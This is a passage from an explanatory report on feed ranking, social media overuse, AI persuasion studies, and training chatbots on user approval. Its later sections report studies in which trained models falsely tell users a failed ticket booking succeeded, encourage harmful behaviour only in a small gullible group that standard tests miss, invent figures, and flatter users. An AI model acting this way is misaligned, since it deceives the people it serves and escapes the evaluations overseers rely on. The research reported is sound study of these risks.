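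Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The ranked feed showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts if they later returned to the chronological feed. Among the few hundred participants who let the researchers record their feeds, seven weeks of using the ranked feed led to 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed. If this explanation is right, the Meta study found no effect because its participants had chosen whom to follow long before anyone switched the ranking off.

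Another possible explanation is that people who start on the chronological feed deliberately chose it, and may react differently from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for traits like a strong wish to be in control. A shortage of participants cannot explain the null result, because the part of the experiment that switched the ranking off had three times as many people as the other part.

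It isn't clear who or what gave X's feed its tilt. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when it was introduced in 2016. The model could have learned the tilt from what people engaged with, or somebody could have chosen it.

### Attention without agreement

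A feed can hold someone's attention without changing her mind because its ranking learns from whether she watched, paused or replied, and none of these signals shows whether she agreed. A post that makes her furious can get the same score as one that persuades her. Training for engagement therefore does not directly reward pushing her opinions in any particular direction, though they may still shift as a side effect, as users' opinions did on X.

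Most of what keeps people watching has little to do with politics. Political content made up about 6% of what Facebook users viewed in 2020, according to Allcott and colleagues. On X, the ranked feed raised entertainment accounts' share of posts from 42% to 52%. Someone could watch cooking videos for three hours without hearing an opinion she might adopt. When political posts do appear, many come from sources she already agrees with, so there is little in her views for them to change.

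The results also depend on which opinions researchers measure. Party loyalty builds over years, and seven weeks of posts are unlikely to undo it. Views about a new prosecution or a foreign leader are less settled, and those are the ones that changed on X.

Deliberately choosing which posts people see can change how they feel about the opposing party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. They moved those posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. The ordinary ranked feed had not changed it in seven weeks. A platform owner could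 presumably use the same method.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Clinicians define addiction more strictly than economists do. They look for someone who persists in a behaviour despite harmful consequences and struggles to control it. The DSM-5, American psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, counts gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not recognise social media addiction. The World Health Organization's manual includes gaming disorder, while the DSM-5 lists it as a condition for further study, as Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*.

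The economists' definition of addiction has no threshold, so someone who loses twelve minutes a day to weak self-control counts as slightly addicted, and someone who loses two hours counts as much more addicted. The finding that self-control problems cause 31% of use therefore doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicts.

Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on how addiction is measured. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that returns to their 2020 experiment, report that 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience associated with moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one associated with more severe addiction. But some of these experiences can have other causes. For example, more than 70% often or always checked their phone immediately on waking, which someone might do because they are on call for work. More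 than half of participants said they used their smartphone too much, but only 19% thought it made their life worse. Many people evidently regret some of their use without thinking that it harms them overall, and this regret may be all they mean when they call themselves addicted.

The experiment supports both sides. A temporary payment had lasting effects, and participants were willing to pay for limits on their use. Economists look for the same signs in smoking and drinking. But participants also cut their use by more than a third for a couple of dollars a day, and most of those who set limits kept them. Many of them could stop for the evening once somebody gave them a reason or a tool. "Addiction" fits better as a description of a tendency that varies from person to person than as a claim that users are helpless.

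### Teenagers and short videos

The screen-time and deactivation experiments enrolled only adults, although much of the public argument concerns teenagers. Young people's mental health has clearly got worse in the United States. Between 2008 and 2022, scores on a standard scale of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations among people aged 18 to 24. Some researchers blame social media for much of this decline, while others think the evidence for that is too weak.

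The dispute is hard to settle because most of the evidence is trends and correlations. If unhappy girls spend more time on Instagram, the app may be making them unhappy, or they may be turning to it because they are already unhappy. Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to the participants in their own experiment and compared the results with the experimental ones. The errors were large enough to matter and were not consistently in one direction, so nobody could correct the correlational studies just by lowering their estimates.

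In their experiment, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the effect on every other group was less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. This fits the common worry that Instagram harms young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the evidence that the groups differed was borderline. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, helped people over 35 more than younger people.

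Evidence from Facebook's early years suggests that ranking is not the only cause of harm. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, whose work Allcott and colleagues discuss, found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when the site had no news feed. If the finding is right, something else about the site caused the harm, perhaps how easily students could compare themselves with classmates. A platform could still have that problem even if its ranking were harmless.

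Studies of school phone restrictions provide some evidence about adolescents. At least 37 US states had such laws or policies by May 2026, and Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which restrictions improved pupils' wellbeing or academic performance. These studies compare schools or periods with different rules. They provide little evidence about using feeds late at night, because they cover phone use during the school day, including messages and games.

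The 2020 experiments also predate much of the growth of short videos. The policy brief suggests that curated feeds of short clips may be among the most engaging designs in social media. It also suggests that people under 18 may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, though they may gain more from the entertainment and social contact. The estimate of 48 minutes could therefore be too low for a fifteen-year-old on a video app today. Effects were similar in participants under 30, whose average age was 24, but applying that result to someone nine years younger on a different kind of app is still a guess.

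### Typical users and vulnerable ones

The effect varied widely among participants in the 2020 experiment. According to the same brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day, or over 600 hours a year, for 13%. The 13% therefore account for more than a quarter of all the excess time, and the 22% for less than a twentieth.

An average effect on wellbeing can hide the same kind of spread. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of 6% of users by a full standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.06 standard deviations. The average would be the same if everyone improved by that barely noticeable amount, but Facebook would be a serious problem for some users only in the first case. The deactivation experiment can't fully distinguish the two cases because the researchers couldn't observe the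 same person with and without Facebook at the same time.

Hours of use are a poor guide to who suffers. People who used Facebook or Instagram more than the median did not gain significantly more from leaving, and neither did people who began in a worse emotional state. In the screen-time experiment, the bonus and the limits most helped people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down or had scored higher on the addiction questionnaire.

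The most compulsive users may also be missing from the results. Fewer than one in 500 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample, and everyone in it had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week. Anyone who could not face six weeks without Instagram would have declined, so the experiment cannot show how leaving would have affected them.

The brief estimates that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so the typical user probably comes out ahead. These figures compare each person's use with that person's own alternatives and ignore the possibility that people stay mainly because everyone else does. They are also totals, so one person's enjoyment can offset another's lost sleep.

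Time limits could help the people who lose most without taking the apps away from everyone else. Most large platforms and phones already offer them, but few people use them, partly because companies place them deep in settings menus. Most of the built-in versions also let users override the limit at once. In the experiment, the surveys showed people how to set limits that matched their own wishes, and 89% did so. A company that prompted its users in the same way would also learn which users wanted to use its app less.

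## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

A feed selects from existing items and learns from what holds people's attention, not from whether they agree. A chatbot can write its own arguments and answer a person's specific doubts, and its operator can tell it to change that person's mind. Researchers have tested how well chatbots do this by having people and AI models argue for the same opinion and comparing the results.

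*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The experiments cover 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Software paired participants at random with a person or an AI model, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, because people's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice. If people who start at 50 finish at 51 after the neutral chat and at 63 after the argument, the argument moved them 12 points.

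The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers instructed to argue with facts and evidence.

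The AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments. Laypeople moved it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3 in an analysis that also included the third experiment. These figures come from different sets of conversations, so the gap is easier to judge within a single experiment. There, the debaters moved opinion by 6.0 points less than the AI did. The canvassers moved it by 5.9 points less than the AI, although they received the topics a week early and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

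Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 318 persuaders, and none exceeded the AI's. But the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, so the researchers could have missed an exceptionally persuasive debater. They also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

### Why the AI won

The researchers then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

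Slowing the AI down made much more difference. The researchers made some of the models wait about as long as a debater before replying, and told them to write messages of about the same length. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day with the formula

next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words, to bring the final average back to 51.

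| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between people and AI. This suggests that the AI was about as persuasive per claim as a person, but could make about three times as many claims per conversation.

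The methods people used do not seem to explain why they were less persuasive than the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were as persuasive as the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over the conversations that relied less on facts was 6.0 points.

The evidence that making more claims persuades people is partly correlational, because slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, though these two ratings fell only about half as far. The data also don't show why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader.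 People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The chat software may have exaggerated the gap between AI and human persuaders by slowing the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would respond faster.

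### Earlier contests were closer

Studies of older models often found that people and machines persuaded about equally well. One of the best known, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Without information about its opponent, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than people. When it was given the opponent's age, gender, education, politics and similar details, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. The same details did not measurably help human debaters.

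The 2026 results suggest that the near-tie arose partly because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which removed the advantage that mattered most in the later contest. Their participants also had to argue for an assigned side, and in most conditions they became more attached to it. People are harder to persuade while they are arguing the opposite case than when they are reading and replying.

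Another objection to the early contests was that the people in them had little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying both the quiz-takers and the human persuaders. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, while a partner tried to steer them towards either a right or a wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and the paid human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was largest when it argued for a wrong answer, with participants following it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

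Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once it became clear that the AI was unreliable. Quiz questions have right answers, which people can use to judge a partner. Someone discussing housing policy with a chatbot may never find out which of its claims were wrong, so this kind of resistance could develop much more slowly in politics.

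Liu and colleagues thought Claude might have had an advantage because it wrote with more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in the conversations from their own study and found that the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, so conviction can't explain the later result. For typed conversation at full speed, the 2026 experiments supersede the older findings that AI and people were equally persuasive.

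### Size, training and instructions

If volume is what persuades, a developer could increase it in several ways. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared those ways in an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. They wanted to know what makes one AI more persuasive than another, and they had no human persuaders for comparison.

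Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points, on top of roughly 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. Later training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Based on the size trend alone, a gain that large would require more than a hundred times the computing power.

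The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's change of opinion to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. For the commercial models it added only about 0.6, perhaps because their drafts were too alike to offer much choice. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

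One of the open models had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to a preprint of the 2025 paper, choosing among drafts raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. This method can work with a small model, but it requires records of which conversations changed people's minds. The UK AI Security Institute does not release most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because someone could use them for this purpose.

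Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Techniques that campaigners and psychologists favour did worse than the instruction to use facts. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, did worse even than the basic instruction to be persuasive. The experiment tested these techniques only as AI models carried them out in text, so it is weak evidence of how well they work when a skilled canvasser uses them in person.

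Personalisation has worried the public more than any of these methods, especially since Cambridge Analytica's claims about targeting voters in 2016. In the 2025 project, it added an average of 0.43 points and never more than 1, whether the researchers put personal details in the instructions or used them in training. This seems to conflict with the large gain that Salvi and colleagues reported, but their estimate was very uncertain. The true increase in the odds could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 161%. Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect can easily overstate its size. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

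Personal details may still matter in ways these experiments could not detect. The experiments tested whether giving an AI someone's age and politics made it more persuasive to that person on a fixed topic. A campaign can also use such details to decide whom to contact, when, and about what.

### False claims that persuade

Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. In the 2025 project, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and many of the additional claims were wrong.

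The researchers then combined the best model, training and instructions to see how much a determined persuader could achieve. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers chose persuasion as the goal, but in most of these conversations nobody asked for false statements.

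In the 2026 experiments, listeners did little to filter out inaccurate claims, which persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether AI persuasion leaves people better or worse informed therefore depends on which model they talk to and what they would otherwise have heard.

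Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch every misleading argument. David Rand, a psychologist and senior researcher on the 2025 project, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Voters and their candidates

People often care more about who should be president than about a policy proposal in a survey. Before the 2024 American election, Rand and another team tested how well chatbots could persuade people about that choice. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part. Each chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they knew it would try to persuade them.

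Chatbots changed voters' views of candidates less than their views of policies. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, put the effect on views of candidates at about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Opponents of the candidate a chatbot favoured moved more than supporters. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the model that favoured her. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections.

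A shift of 3.9 points on a scale where 100 means certain support for Harris would change the votes only of people near the middle. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 is still going to vote for Trump, so the shift does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters changed sides. In a close election, though, there might be enough people near the middle to matter.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment before national elections in 2025. They reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Many Massachusetts voters had probably given little thought to psychedelics, whereas most Americans had known about Trump for years. The results on X were similar, in that views on newer questions changed but party allegiance did not.

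Here too, the models persuaded mostly by supplying facts and evidence, and some of the facts were wrong. In all three countries, the models that argued for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for candidates on the left, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information that is useful to one side than to the other.

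### From opinions to money and signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment because people can easily give an opinion in a survey and change it without giving anything up. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed a neutral topic with an AI. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

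The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, compared with the neutral chat. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, but most of the difference came from donors giving more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so persuading people with facts had not made it seem colder.

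Participants had only just received this money from the researchers. Persuading them to sign up for monthly charity payments would be a harder test, because giving away 40 pence of an unexpected pound is much easier.

Chatbots can also get people to act politically. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by more than 10 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most action. Learning something new was associated with a change of opinion but not of behaviour, so an AI that only supplies facts could change people's minds without getting them to sign. With this in mind, the researchers told Claude in the donation experiment to explain what an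 individual donation would achieve.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions rated the same positions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the chat to 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

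Only about 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months or less. Someone whom the AI had moved from 50 to about 63 would, on average, have gone back to about 52. A larger share remained in earlier follow-ups because they came sooner. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American voter experiment.

The researchers found no evidence that the donation effect lasted. They gave participants in the fourth experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on how much people donated.

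Hackenburg and colleagues take the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up as evidence that participants had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a fair argument about those points, but some of the other 11 may have been politeness, or agreement that lasted only while the arguments were fresh. Politeness would presumably have helped the human persuaders too, so it can't easily explain why the AI beat them. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, though people who had talked to an AI were no more or less likely to return than those who had talked to a person.

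A campaign trying to win an election this week may not care what people think in ten months, but one conversation per person would achieve little for someone who wants to change a society's opinions permanently. The follow-up measured only how much of the original chats' effect remained, so it doesn't show whether repeated conversations would renew or strengthen the effect, or whether people would tire of them.

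### Who would stay for fourteen minutes?

In the experiments on opinions, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, but most people who receive a political message from a stranger aren't paid to keep reading. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to chat, 1% of them stay to the end, and each of those moves by 13.9 points. The average shift across everyone invited is then about 0.14 points. An advertisement that reached all million people and moved each of them by 0.2 points would have a larger effect.

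The researchers recognise this problem and point to evidence that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more in mass campaigns. A service that people already talk to every day would not have to invite them into a conversation.

All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and a doctor who writes to a patient starts with trust that a stranger doesn't have. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might therefore be less persuasive than a friend or relative. People might also come to trust a chatbot they had used for years, but a single session can't test that.

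### Voice and video

The contests between people and AI all took place in text, which favours a machine that can produce 294 words in under a second. Speech would remove some of that advantage, because listeners can't skim and a practised debater can talk about as fast as most people can comfortably follow. If the AI leads because it makes more claims, its lead should shrink when both sides speak. Canvassers would also be working in the medium they know best. But an AI would not have to pause to think of the next statistic, and a warm synthetic voice might make it more persuasive.

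Research on human-made media gives only modest support to the idea that video is much more persuasive than text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study that found political videos only slightly more persuasive than similar written messages. They also cite an experiment in which attentive, non-judgemental listening during video conversations did not make people more persuasive. Neither study covers realistic video made by AI, which can cheaply generate a different speaker or scene for every viewer.

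Unlike a chat, most video also can't respond to the viewer. In the 2025 project, a fixed 200-word message from an AI moved people by 6 to 7 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation with the same model. A one-way AI video might move people by a similar amount if they watched it with the same attention, but that is an extrapolation from text.

A deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, could exploit the trust people place in that person, such as a daughter or a family doctor. The text experiments, in which the AI argued as a stranger, don't show how much that would add, or what happens when someone watches an AI-made drama for months and absorbs its outlook without noticing an argument. Measuring the drama's effect would require following viewers over the whole period and comparing them with similar people who watched something else.

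## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for pleasing an audience?

In the experiments on persuasion, researchers told AI models which opinion to argue for and measured how much people's opinions changed. A company that runs a chatbot seldom knows whether a reply changed anyone's opinion, but it can see whether the user tapped a thumbs-up or kept talking. It can train the model on those reactions, much as a video app trains its feed on watch time. A language model writes its own material, so training it on approval can produce claims that no person wrote or checked.

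In each round of training, the model writes replies to a message, users or a stand-in for them score the replies, and the training software adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that he plans to quit his job tomorrow. One reply asks about his savings, and another praises his courage. If 50% of users approve of the first kind of reply and 60% approve of the second, each round moves the model a little further towards praise, even though nobody has told it to flatter people.

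Developers can combine approval with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. The company says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the model behaves. The weights matter for the same reason as the number of points Facebook gave a comment.

### Competing for likes

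In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character sketches, one of which described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

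Training then reinforced whichever version the majority preferred. In one variant, the model was also trained to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions, and this generally won over the audience slightly better. The models were instructed to be honest throughout. The one writing social media posts, for example, had to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

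A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the results. For social media posts and campaign statements, it counted a text as disinformation if it contained a number that the source did not. After a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, for instance, an article reported at least 78 deaths, and one trained model's post said 80. For sales pitches, it looked for deceptive or unfair practices. These are the results for the variant that also predicted the audience's thoughts:

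| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or deceptive texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

On social media, both models became more popular, but Qwen invented more numbers and Llama invented fewer. The 188.6% increase in disinformation that El and Zou report for Qwen amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. After these changes, Qwen still invented numbers less often than Llama.

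The simulated readers probably allowed both outcomes because they saw only the two posts and not the article. They could not penalise an invented death toll, so the models got no reward for accuracy in itself, and each learned to write whatever else the readers liked. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers, who have other sources of information, might punish fabrication and so reduce the problem.

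The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers replaced the character sketches with only basic facts such as age, sex, education and income, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The paper's summary simplifies the trade-off. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

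Only the sales gain was tested on real people, and only for Llama. Thirty-eight people compared pitches from before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The significance test treats the choices as independent, though each person made about 24 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty. The result still suggests that a model can learn to please real customers by practising on simulated ones. It provides little evidence about deception, because misleading pitches from this model rose by only about three in a thousand, and two of the checker's three runs showed no increase.

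### A ticket that nobody booked

An earlier experiment produced much more blatant deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. They then trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

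In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly if it admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

The researchers had rewarded the model for satisfying customers and had not asked it to lie. The lie worked because the customer rated the conversation before finding out that there was no ticket. An operator who rewards a model for approval can therefore get deception without intending to. But Williams and colleagues had built a situation in which lying was rewarded, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in real products.

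In another task, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or returning to drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Real users would not all react like that, so the researchers repeated the training with a mixed population. Most users approved of sensible advice, while encouragement won approval only from a small minority whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

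Even when only 2% of users wanted encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else, because this earned the highest reward. If two of 100 users want encouragement, a chatbot that encourages everyone pleases two people, and one that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 98. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. The chatbot learned to do this even when it was not told that the users who wanted encouragement were gullible.

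This kind of targeting is hard to detect from averages. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest) found no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. A tester who posed as an ordinary user would also have missed the targeting.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety training. Even when these made up up to three-quarters of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, though it did better on the standard tests. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The filter could detect a lie about a ticket more easily than a discouraging remark, and the chatbot stopped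 claiming that it had booked the ticket and learned to talk the traveller out of going, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

The researchers also let a trained model write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes openly considered manipulating people for their own benefit. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so they are weak evidence of anything like intent. Whether this learning counts as the machine's own doing is a separate question.

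Model size does not seem to explain the results, since the same harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A more serious weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a few real people who reward bad advice. That is plausible, but the chatbot would also have to identify those people from what they told it. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on approval learned to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were right. That study involved lower stakes, and the model had no information about individual evaluators to exploit.

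### A heart for a goodbye

Meta has tried the method on a much larger model with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to earn more of the heart emojis that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and used its predictions as a reward.

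They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted later use. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in that share went with 8% higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation, but it shows the company was looking for a signal of retention as well as pleasure.

The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot, which gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with zero weight, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. If one message in a thousand received a heart to begin with, a 28% increase would raise the rate to about one in 780.

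The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in the offline tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the prediction model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, and they consider the 0.1 version a reasonable compromise.

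When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when they were ending a conversation warmly, so the model had learned to say goodbye. The researchers had not asked for this and treated it as a fault. A company trying to keep people talking would want the opposite, so training on approval does not always produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations. The result depends on which reaction the company rewards and when people tend to give it.

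### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released a sycophantic model by mistake in April 2025. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the episode.

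Besides paying compliments, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. This behaviour went against the company's published rules for its models, which discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes users' ratings probably made things worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says worsens sycophancy in some cases.

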